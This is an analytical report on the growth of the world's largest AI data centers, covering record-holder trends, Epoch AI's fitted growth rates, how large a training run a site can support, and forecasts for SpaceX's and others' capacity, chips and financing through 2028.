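Prometheus probably never held the record. If it had only 419,000 H100-equivalents in late May, it is unlikely to have had 490,000 in February. Fairwater Atlanta may have led briefly in June, since Epoch AI had projected that it would have about 740,000 one day before Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million, but the dates are too uncertain to establish the order.

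xAI's converted sites have led for slightly more than half of the whole period. Without them, the record would have gone from 80,000 at Papillion to about 1.02 million at Abilene in November 2026. That is growth of 3.1 times a year, compared with 3.7 times if the same calculation ends with Colossus 2. At the trend rate, Colossus 2's lead over Abilene is worth about four months. The true effect of the conversions on the record was probably smaller, because other companies would have bought some of xAI's chips and might have opened their own sites sooner.

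Google had the largest site at the start, though xAI's announcement got much more attention. Measured by power, Google's Papillion site was still ahead of Colossus 1 after the first 100,000 chips came online at Colossus 1, and xAI took the lead only in February 2025. Google's older chips did less than half as much computation per watt as xAI's.

### How Epoch AI fitted the trend

When a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises along a straight line. Epoch AI therefore took the logarithm of each record and used a regression to find the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points:

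ln(capacity) = a + b × years since August 11, 2024

The slope b is about 1.19, so capacity grows by a factor of e^1.19, or 3.3, each year and doubles every 0.69 ÷ 1.19 = 0.58 years, or seven months. The line starts at 93,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says it used ten past observations, but its published data contain only nine. A regression on those nine gives the same slope and starting value, so any tenth observation made no visible difference.

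The growth rate is uncertain because it is fitted to only nine points covering less than two years. Leaving out the two records from 2024 lowers it to 2.8 times a year. Leaving out Prometheus instead and adding the two records at Colossus 2 raises it to 3.6. The points are also not independent, since New Carlisle set three of the nine records as Amazon opened more buildings on the same campus. A list of records also omits the months when nothing larger opened, so a slowdown shows up only after a long gap.

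Epoch AI also expects its capacity estimate for a record holder to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and the date to be within three months. At this growth rate, a three-month error in the date has about the same effect as a 1.35-fold error in capacity. To measure the combined effect, Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities 1,000 times, identifying the records and refitting the line each time. Annual growth was 2.3-fold at the 5th percentile and 5.1-fold at the 95th, so the doubling time could plausibly be five to ten months.

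The September study describes a weakness in that method. Selecting the records again from altered data favors sites whose capacity happened to go up. In the power study, Epoch AI kept the same six record events in all 10,000 simulations. The growth rates ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, around a central estimate of 2.3. Random errors in the dates tend to flatten the line, so the bottom of that range is probably too low.

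Older data suggest slower growth. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5 times a year. Its power figures rise from 13 MW for Summit, the largest AI supercomputer in January 2019, to 280 MW for Colossus in 2025, which is growth of about 1.65 times a year. Power growth seems to have sped up, since 1.65 is below the 90% confidence interval for the recent trend (1.9 to 2.7). The evidence that growth in computing capacity sped up is weaker, because 2.5 is within the simulated range.

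### Colossus 2 and the trend line

The June study fitted its trend line to data that ended in May 2026, so Colossus 2 is a useful test of it. The line was at about 1.45 million H100-equivalents at the end of November, and Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million, only 2% higher.

The match depends partly on timing. Epoch AI based its estimate on an image from October 28, when the trend line was at about 1.3 million and Colossus 2 was about 14% above it. In mid-June the site had been about a third above the line, near the top of the study's 90% prediction interval. The line kept rising over the summer while SpaceX was finishing MiniHard, which narrowed the gap. Because growth of 3.3 times a year comes in jumps, a forecast for any given month can easily be off by a third even if the trend continues.

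Colossus 2 was also close to the power trend. Extending the September study's trend line to October 28 gives about 1,300 MW, 4% more than the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI estimates for the site.

### More power and more computing per watt

Computing capacity equals power multiplied by the computation that the chips do per unit of power. The growth rates therefore multiply:

| Part | Calculation | Growth per year |
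|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | doubles every 7 months: 2^(12/7) | 3.3 times |
| IT power | doubles every 10 months: 2^(12/10) | 2.3 times |
| Computing per watt | 3.3 ÷ 2.3 | 1.4 times |

The remaining factor is consistent with an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth comes from power and 30% from better chips. If companies stopped adding power and only replaced their chips, the record would take about two years to double instead of seven months.

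The factor of 1.4 is less certain than the close agreement suggests. The confidence interval for power alone gives a range of 1.2 to 1.7. The record holders also use different chips, so efficiency has not risen steadily. It jumped from 750 to 1,150 H100-equivalents per megawatt when Microsoft took the lead with NVIDIA's newer chips, then fell back to 750 when Amazon regained it with Trainium2. Between xAI's sites, efficiency rose from 720 in September 2024 to 1,180 in October 2026, a factor of only 1.26 a year. Starting from Google's older chips at Papillion gives a factor of almost 1.8 a year.

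A site's efficiency hardly changes until its owner installs a new generation of chips. New Carlisle more than doubled its power in nine months and its computing capacity grew by the same proportion, so almost all of its growth came from construction.

### Can the largest site outgrow the industry?

The largest site has been growing faster than the industry as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

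A site that grows 3.3 times a year in an industry that grows 2.5 times takes a larger share of the chips every year. This cannot continue forever, but it could for quite a while. In December 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, just over 2% of the 20.2 million that chip makers had sold by then.

The leading developers have also been increasing their share. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and its electric power roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

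| Developer | Compute used in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together, the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30% of what chip makers had sold. This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Developers with enough money can still rent or buy some of the rest.

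### Training runs have grown even faster

Training compute has grown by a factor of four to six a year (90% confidence interval). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Power & grid demand* lists Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and by September 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no larger training run. There may have been one, because developers seldom publish their training compute, and Epoch AI marks many of its own estimates as speculative. For Claude Opus 4, for example, it estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ likely. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would reach about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026.

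Power and efficiency account for only part of the growth in training compute. *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year. Combined with a 40% annual gain in efficiency, that would make training runs 2.8 times larger each year. The remaining factor of about 1.8 has to come from other changes, such as longer runs, lower numerical precision or less idle time. These estimates cover somewhat different periods, so the 1.8 is rough.

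### How a run can outgrow its site

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the largest site grows 3.3-fold, a run has to get about 1.5 times as much compute from each unit of the site's capacity every year. Doubling the length of the run, or doubling the compute available to it in some other way, would cover the difference for 20 months.

Longer runs soon bring diminishing returns. If a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and has to use the largest site available when training starts, a longer run must start earlier, at a smaller site. At the trend rate, the total number of operations is highest when the run lasts 1 ÷ 1.19 years, or about ten months. A run of that length takes three times as long as a 100-day run but performs only 1.6 times as many operations by the same date. The calculation leaves out improvements in training methods, which make a later start even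 more attractive, and the possibility of adding chips during the run.

A developer can also enlarge a training run by using a larger share of the site's chips. A run that uses a quarter of them can grow fourfold this way, but after that the developer has to wait for more construction.

Chips run faster at lower precision, doing about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Newer chips are faster still on 4-bit numbers. But each halving of precision gives only a one-time speedup, and with too few bits, rounding errors keep the model from learning properly. In the past, new number formats took three to four years to spread widely, according to the 2025 newsletter in which Epoch AI reported the nine-month doubling. An operation on 4-bit numbers also does less useful work than one on 16-bit numbers, so the operation count overstates the gain.

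Connecting several sites may offer the most room for larger training runs. In December 2025, the Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI used 1.74 million in total. Combining them all would have made a training cluster about seven times as large as Abilene, but OpenAI would have had to stop using the chips for anything else. Anthropic's total was about 2.5 times the capacity of the New Carlisle site.

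Even at 1,000 kilometers, bandwidth is a bigger obstacle than distance, since light travels that far through fiber in about five milliseconds. Fifty links of 800 gigabits per second would take 0.8 seconds to carry the corrections for the two-trillion-parameter model in the Memphis example. That would add a tolerable 8% to a ten-second step if the chips had to wait, but the developer also has to keep both sites running at the same time and handle chips that run at different speeds.

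Few companies besides Google seem to train across several campuses at the largest scale. Epoch AI called clusters of this kind "uncommon today" in its June study, though developers have demonstrated them at a smaller scale. Once a developer has connected all its sites, its training runs can grow only as fast as its total compute. That compute may grow fourfold a year while the developer is gaining market share, but its growth rate must eventually approach the industry's.

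### The largest run that Colossus 2 could support

An upper bound on the size of a run follows from the site's peak speed, the length of the run and its utilization, which is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. With 30% utilization and a run of 100 days, the calculation for Colossus 2 is:

1.475 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.30 × 8.64 million seconds = 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations

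This is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It is a bound only under these assumptions.

| Assumptions, all with 30% utilization | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 100 days, 8-bit numbers | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 15 |
| Whole site, 200 days, 8-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 30 |
| Whole site, 100 days, 16-bit numbers | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
| A quarter of the site, 100 days, 8-bit numbers | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 4 |

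If training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest would now need 62% of the bound. Even with sixfold yearly growth, it would need about 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which still fits. But with 16-bit numbers, a run on the fivefold trend would already need more than the whole site for 100 days. Whether sites are about to limit training therefore depends mostly on how large the unpublished runs are. Developers have a great deal of room if the largest is still close to Grok 4's size, but if it has followed the trend, the room in a single site would last only a little over a year.

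### Why most runs are much smaller

Known training runs have used far less power than the largest sites can provide. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most power-intensive run to date drew just over 100 MW. That is less than a tenth of the IT power at Colossus 2.

Newly released models are smaller than the newest sites could support, partly because training starts well before release, when the largest sites are smaller. The forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that the largest models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had sizes suited to 100,000 H100s. Colossus 1 had that many in September 2024. With growth of 3.3 times a year, a 14-month lag makes a run a quarter as large as the newest site could support.

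The owner may also have rented out part of the site. Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 GPUs. Since Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, most of the GPUs Google rents are probably at Colossus 2, where they would make up nearly a fifth of the total. Anthropic uses some of the others, and Cursor also has access.

Developers also need compute for inference, which means answering users' requests. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's chip-user estimates. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, all of OpenAI's final runs used less than a quarter of its compute. A quarter of Colossus 2 would support a run four times the size of Grok 4's.

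Developers use so much compute for experiments because a mistake in a large run is expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said a developer should be sure of its algorithm before committing to the large run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A larger site allows more of these experiments even if no single run fills it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Colossus 2, which now holds the record, has roughly four times the capacity of that site and could complete about 80.

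Better training methods can also make a larger run unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5. Grok 4 took about eight times as many operations as GPT-5, yet the publication Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better.

A very large model is also expensive to run. Nesov argued in a forum comment that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough NVIDIA NVL72 racks to serve a larger one to all its users. xAI had fewer users, so it could offer a bigger model sooner. A developer in OpenAI's position gains little from training a model it cannot yet serve.

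Reinforcement learning further weakens the connection between the size of a training run and the size of a site. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Much of the computation can go into producing the attempts, which small groups of chips can do on their own, as in inference. These groups mainly need an updated copy of the model from time to time. At 8 bits per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model would take 20 seconds to send over a single 800-gigabit-per-second link. A developer can therefore adjust the model at one site and produce the attempts wherever it has spare chips, including rented ones in other states.

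## Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Published forecasts differ on whether growth in AI compute will speed up, hold steady or slow down over the next two years, though some are compatible because they are about different quantities. SpaceX plans to add several times its present capacity in 2027. Epoch AI expects the largest site to grow no faster than it has since 2024. Other forecasters expect long lead times, a shortage of chips or a lack of money to slow growth.

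### SpaceX's plan for 2027

SpaceX had 400 MW of computing capacity in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.4 GW a year later, according to figures collected by Bavto (2026), and it expects a little over 2 GW by the end of 2026. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Musk said on the August earnings call that he "conservatively" aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and perhaps well over 10. He expected the company's total to be closer to 10 GW than to 5 by the end of that year. News outlets simplified this differently. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives "up to 10 gigawatts", while Longport gives a range of 5 to 10.

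Knuhtsen and colleagues report that by November SpaceX had raised its target to about 13 GW, which they compare with everything Google built between 1999 and 2026. The 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think the plan is possible. They count 3.6 GW under construction and have identified sites for more than 9 GW, including some at Starbase, SpaceX's rocket base in Texas. The largest proposal is Colossus 3 in Cochise County, Arizona, for which SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote planned for December 9. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for the site, and gas turbines may supply it in the meantime.

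In late October SpaceX had about 1.6 GW of IT power in operation. Finishing everything under construction would bring it to about 5 GW. The rest of the 10 GW would have to come from buildings that crews had not started as of November. At MiniHard's pace, their frames would have to start going up by May or June 2027.

SemiAnalysis, which published both articles, has been too optimistic about SpaceX before. In 2025 it predicted that Colossus 2 would be the first gigawatt data center, but Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached a gigawatt of facility power first. MiniHard also opened one to three months later than SemiAnalysis expected.

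### The trend for the largest site

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed every known site that might become the world's largest and concluded that, through 2028, the record size was unlikely to grow faster than its trend of 3.3 times a year. The sites on its list fall below that trend from 2027.

| Forecast date | Expected record holder | Forecast H100-equivalents | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
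| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight site | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS's Cedar Rapids campus | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| January 2028 | Meta's Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |

Epoch AI described Hyperion and Cedar Rapids as a return to the trend, though Hyperion would be near the bottom of the study's 90% prediction interval. Both campuses now look likely to open later than expected in June. Epoch AI has moved Hyperion's opening to December 2028. It had expected Cedar Rapids to open in mid-November 2026 with 990,000 H100-equivalents, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but the campus was missing from Epoch AI's top five later that month.

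The gap widens during 2028. By the end of the year, the trend line reaches about 17.5 million H100-equivalents, which would take 7 GW of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips at a single site. Extending the separate trend for power gives about 8 GW. The largest site Epoch AI expects to be complete in 2028 is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW. Colossus 3 could come close to the trend if SpaceX built all of it by then, but the county hasn't approved it yet. Unless someone builds a very large site that is not yet visible, the record for the largest site will grow more slowly in 2028.

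### The argument from lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from September 2025, argues that compute growth will slow because investors fund it in stages, wait for the returns on one stage before funding the next, and have to wait longer each time. They spend in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, because they don't know how much a far larger stock of compute would earn. Each stage takes longer than the one before it because larger sums have to buy things that take longer to make.

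| Developer's investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rented GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
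| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold steps. If each step took one more year, the delay would be about two years instead of five. A five-year delay requires the waits to accumulate from one step to the next, which is the weaker part of the argument because companies can start a new step before the previous one has paid off. Microsoft, for example, has signed contracts for capacity that will arrive in 2028. When projects overlap, a long lead time postpones each of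 them but has much less effect on the growth rate.

Developers' spending has so far shown no sign of slowing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending is growing faster than the essay's rate of 2.2 times a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The lead times in the table have been fairly accurate for new campuses, since New Carlisle and Abilene each took a little over two years to reach a gigawatt, but Colossus 2 took 13 to 15.5 months. The essay cites the 122 days at Colossus 1 as a reason for doubt and says each tenfold increase might add only four months. There is less reason to doubt its figures for chip factories, because no company has shown it can build one in a year.

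The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the largest training systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year between GPT-4's cluster in 2022 and the Abilene campus in 2026, and it predicts slower growth after 2028. Recent proposals also hint at a slowdown. In the first half of 2026, developers proposed new sites of more than 100 MW at about the record pace of 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). If a campus takes two to three years to complete, a level pace of proposals now would mean slower growth in 2028 and 2029. But developers propose far more than they build, so they could still finish more each year by building a larger share of what they propose.

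### Where the forecasts conflict

SpaceX could reach 10 GW without any single site exceeding Epoch AI's trend for data-center size. At the end of 2027, the trend line will be at 5.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 GW of Vera Rubin chips. Five sites of that size would be enough.

SpaceX's larger figures are for power and cooling infrastructure, which adds no compute until chips are installed. Musk has a tentative target of 20 GW by the end of 2027 but expects to have about 15 GW because roughly a quarter of the projects will run late, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. If the 10 GW is facility power, it would correspond to only 7.4 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's ratio.

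The lead-time essay covers all the compute a developer owns. It says training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two while developers shift compute from other uses, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's trend for single sites before about 2027.

SpaceX's plan conflicts with the lead-time argument. The plan would cost $300 billion to $500 billion in 2027, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The essay predicts that a developer investing that much would have to wait for a new chip factory. SpaceX can avoid the wait only by getting chips that existing factories would otherwise have made for someone else.

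### How far ahead a forecaster can see

Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started and only if the developer has a good chance of finishing it. This works well for campuses that take two years to build, but a forecast made a year ahead can't include a building that takes eight months, because construction won't have started.

| Site | Earliest public sign | First operation | Warning |
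|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Land clearing, December 2024 | End of 2028 (forecast) | 4 years |
| New Carlisle | Land clearing, February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| MiniHard | Frame, March 2026 | Between late September and October 28, 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| MACROHARDRR | Purchase announced, December 30, 2025 | Probably by June 15, 2026 | 5.5 months |
| Colossus 1 | Project announced, June 5, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 3 months |

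Satellite images also give less detail about a fast project. Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days, but sharp ones are sporadic. A ten-week gap hardly matters at Hyperion, but at MACROHARDRR, crews were starting the main cooling array in one of Epoch AI's dated observations, and the building was probably in use in another ten weeks later.

Epoch AI expected Hyperion and Prometheus about a year too early, because it could see the plans but not the delays, and it expected MiniHard four months too late. A forecast that adds up visible sites will therefore tend to overstate how much slow builders finish on time and leave out much of what fast builders will add.

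Equipment orders can signal new capacity earlier than construction does. SemiAnalysis says it told its clients on June 23, six weeks before Musk announced his target, that an order for 5 to 10 GW in 2027 was circulating among suppliers. It sells this information, so the public usually learns of such orders later and can't check how many fall through.

### Colossus 2's moving forecast

Epoch AI's June study projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and that the next record would come 15 months later, in October 2027. In August, Epoch AI forecast that the site would grow from 946 MW to 1,531 MW by late February 2027, and on November 6 it still listed 1,531 MW as the final size. Three weeks later, it raised its figure for current capacity to 1,246 MW and its forecast for the first quarter of 2027 to 1,776 MW.

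New capacity had therefore partly filled the lull within four months of its expected start. At the site's average efficiency, 1,776 MW would provide about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch AI had expected from Google's Goodnight site in October 2027. The June forecast was that no data center would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. That may still prove literally correct, but Colossus 2 itself unexpectedly kept growing. Its growth has kept the record close to the trend line, which will reach about 2.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March.

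In December, Musk gave a much higher target of about 2.5 GW by early January, or nearly 3 million H100-equivalents. That would be 1.8 times the trend line and well above the June study's 90% prediction interval, which tops out at 2.2 million. With cooling, the site could draw up to 3.4 GW, while the city of Memphis peaks at about 2 GW, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*.

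SpaceX's past spending suggests a lower figure. Colossus 2 gained 456 MW between early April and mid-June. At the site's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, this would have cost about $17 billion, close to the $15.8 billion SpaceX spent on AI infrastructure in the second quarter. In August its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said that capital spending in each of the next two quarters might be similar, according to Longport. That spending would pay for about 0.8 GW over the two quarters and bring Colossus 2 to roughly 1.8 GW by the end of the year, almost exactly Epoch AI's forecast. SpaceX could exceed this if it spent more than Johnsen expected or if NVIDIA let it pay for chips later.

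Colossus 2 has mostly reached its milestones a few months later than Musk said it would. The site passed a gigawatt of total power three to five months after he announced a gigawatt-scale cluster in January 2026. The chips he promised for the first days of October were running by October 28. A delay of one to five months from early January would put the doubling to 2.5 GW between early February and early June 2027, which is consistent with a spring opening for Gun Range. Spring is therefore a more realistic date than early January. The record would then be somewhat above the trend line but within the prediction interval.

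### Chips

Growing from 2 GW to 10 GW would take about 2.2 million Vera Rubin GPUs, based on the figures given earlier for a 1,200 MW campus. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* gives a similar number. These chips would provide about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Global sales are growing quickly enough to make this conceivable. If they continue to grow 2.5-fold each year, chip makers will sell about 75 million H100-equivalents in 2027. But chips take around three months to install, so they have to be sold by September to be in use by the end of the year. About 60 million would be sold in the 12 months before then, and SpaceX would need a third of them. If it wanted 13 GW in total, it would need nearly half.

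SpaceX would need an even larger share of NVIDIA's output, because other companies make some of the world's AI chips. Musk has said SpaceX will use only NVIDIA's chips and expects a "significant share" of the company's supply in 2027, Longport reports. SpaceX therefore can't benefit directly when other chipmakers increase production. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but those chips go to companies such as Google and Anthropic.

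Chip makers can do little to increase production in 2027 beyond what they have already planned, since upgrading a factory takes about two years. If SpaceX gets its chips, most of its growth will come from chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers. Total compute would grow about as fast as before, with more of it in SpaceX's buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a large acceleration in production would require dramatic economic changes, because AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

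### Money

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $38 billion at Colossus 2. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Few AI developers can pay this much from their own revenue, but Anthropic's example shows that they may not need to fund capacity that way.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $34.5 billion of that debt finances more than 1 GW of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of this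 protected debt carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection.

The other $15.2 billion is for 1.43 GW of data centers at five sites, where Google has promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. The chips and buildings together cost up to about $45 billion per gigawatt, which is within the range of the other estimates.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, and the evidence for this is good for deals of this size. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose above $47 billion a year, some of them without a guarantee. But about 90% of the debt had some support from Broadcom or Google. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW of deployments through 2028, which would require nearly $700 billion for chips at the same price. A fall in demand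 for AI could hurt the borrowers and their guarantors at the same time.

The Information, reporting on a panel with executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because a small cloud company pays more to borrow than one backed by Google.

Even the hyperscalers are running short of operating cash. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, combined spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though Meta would reach that point in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

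These companies are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Reaching the crossover therefore doesn't force them to stop building, but it makes their plans depend more on investor confidence.

Analysts expect hyperscaler spending to level off. The consensus figures in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028. If the cost per gigawatt stays constant and chips become 40% more efficient each year, the compute this spending buys would grow 2.6 times in 2026, 2.0 times in 2027 and 1.5 times in 2028. The 2026 result is close to the actual growth in chip sales, so the method seems reasonable. The spending forecasts are less reliable, since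 analysts raised their 2026 estimate from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July. A similar revision for 2027 would more than erase that year's slowdown.

SpaceX's plan will be much harder to finance. It implies spending $75 billion to $125 billion a quarter in 2027, compared with about $16 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect NVIDIA to help finance the chips and customers to keep paying very high rents. But customers pay those rents because finished capacity is scarce, and another 8 GW would ease the shortage. Axios reports that SpaceX's shares were trading below their June offering price in August, partly because investors doubted that AI infrastructure would earn enough.

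Given the sites, chips and money, SpaceX seems more likely to have a total of 5 to 7 GW at the end of 2027 than 10 GW or more. It already had about 5 GW running or under construction in November. Even 5 GW would be more than double its expected capacity at the end of 2026.

### What a warehouse purchase signals

SpaceX and xAI have installed large amounts of compute soon after taking over industrial buildings. The Electrolux factory had 278 MW of IT power 11 months after xAI leased it. The Tulane Road warehouse had about 490 MW after 13 months, and MACROHARDRR probably had up to 456 MW after less than six months. If SpaceX buys another warehouse, a forecaster could reasonably expect it to have 300 to 500 MW within about a year.

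The same purchase by another company would be much weaker evidence. The building costs around 1% of the finished site, so a buyer can abandon the plan cheaply or use the property for something else. SoftBank, for example, bought the Lordstown car plant to make data-center equipment, not to run computers in it. Turbine orders, requests to the utility and new chillers are better evidence because they cost more and have fewer other uses.

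A warehouse purchase is also better evidence of where chips will go than of how many there will be. If NVIDIA's output for the year is largely fixed, a new SpaceX warehouse may leave fewer chips for other companies' data centers. The purchase matters more for forecasts of the largest site than for forecasts of total compute, because a site can grow quickly if the warehouse is next door.

SpaceX could not meet its plan for 2027 with converted warehouses alone. Adding 8 GW would take 16 to 29 warehouses of 278 to 490 MW each, all with enough gas or grid power nearby. This helps explain why SpaceX is looking at Starbase and the Arizona desert. But a company could still buy a warehouse in late 2027 and have it running well before the end of 2028, so today's construction sites can't account for all the compute that will be available by then.
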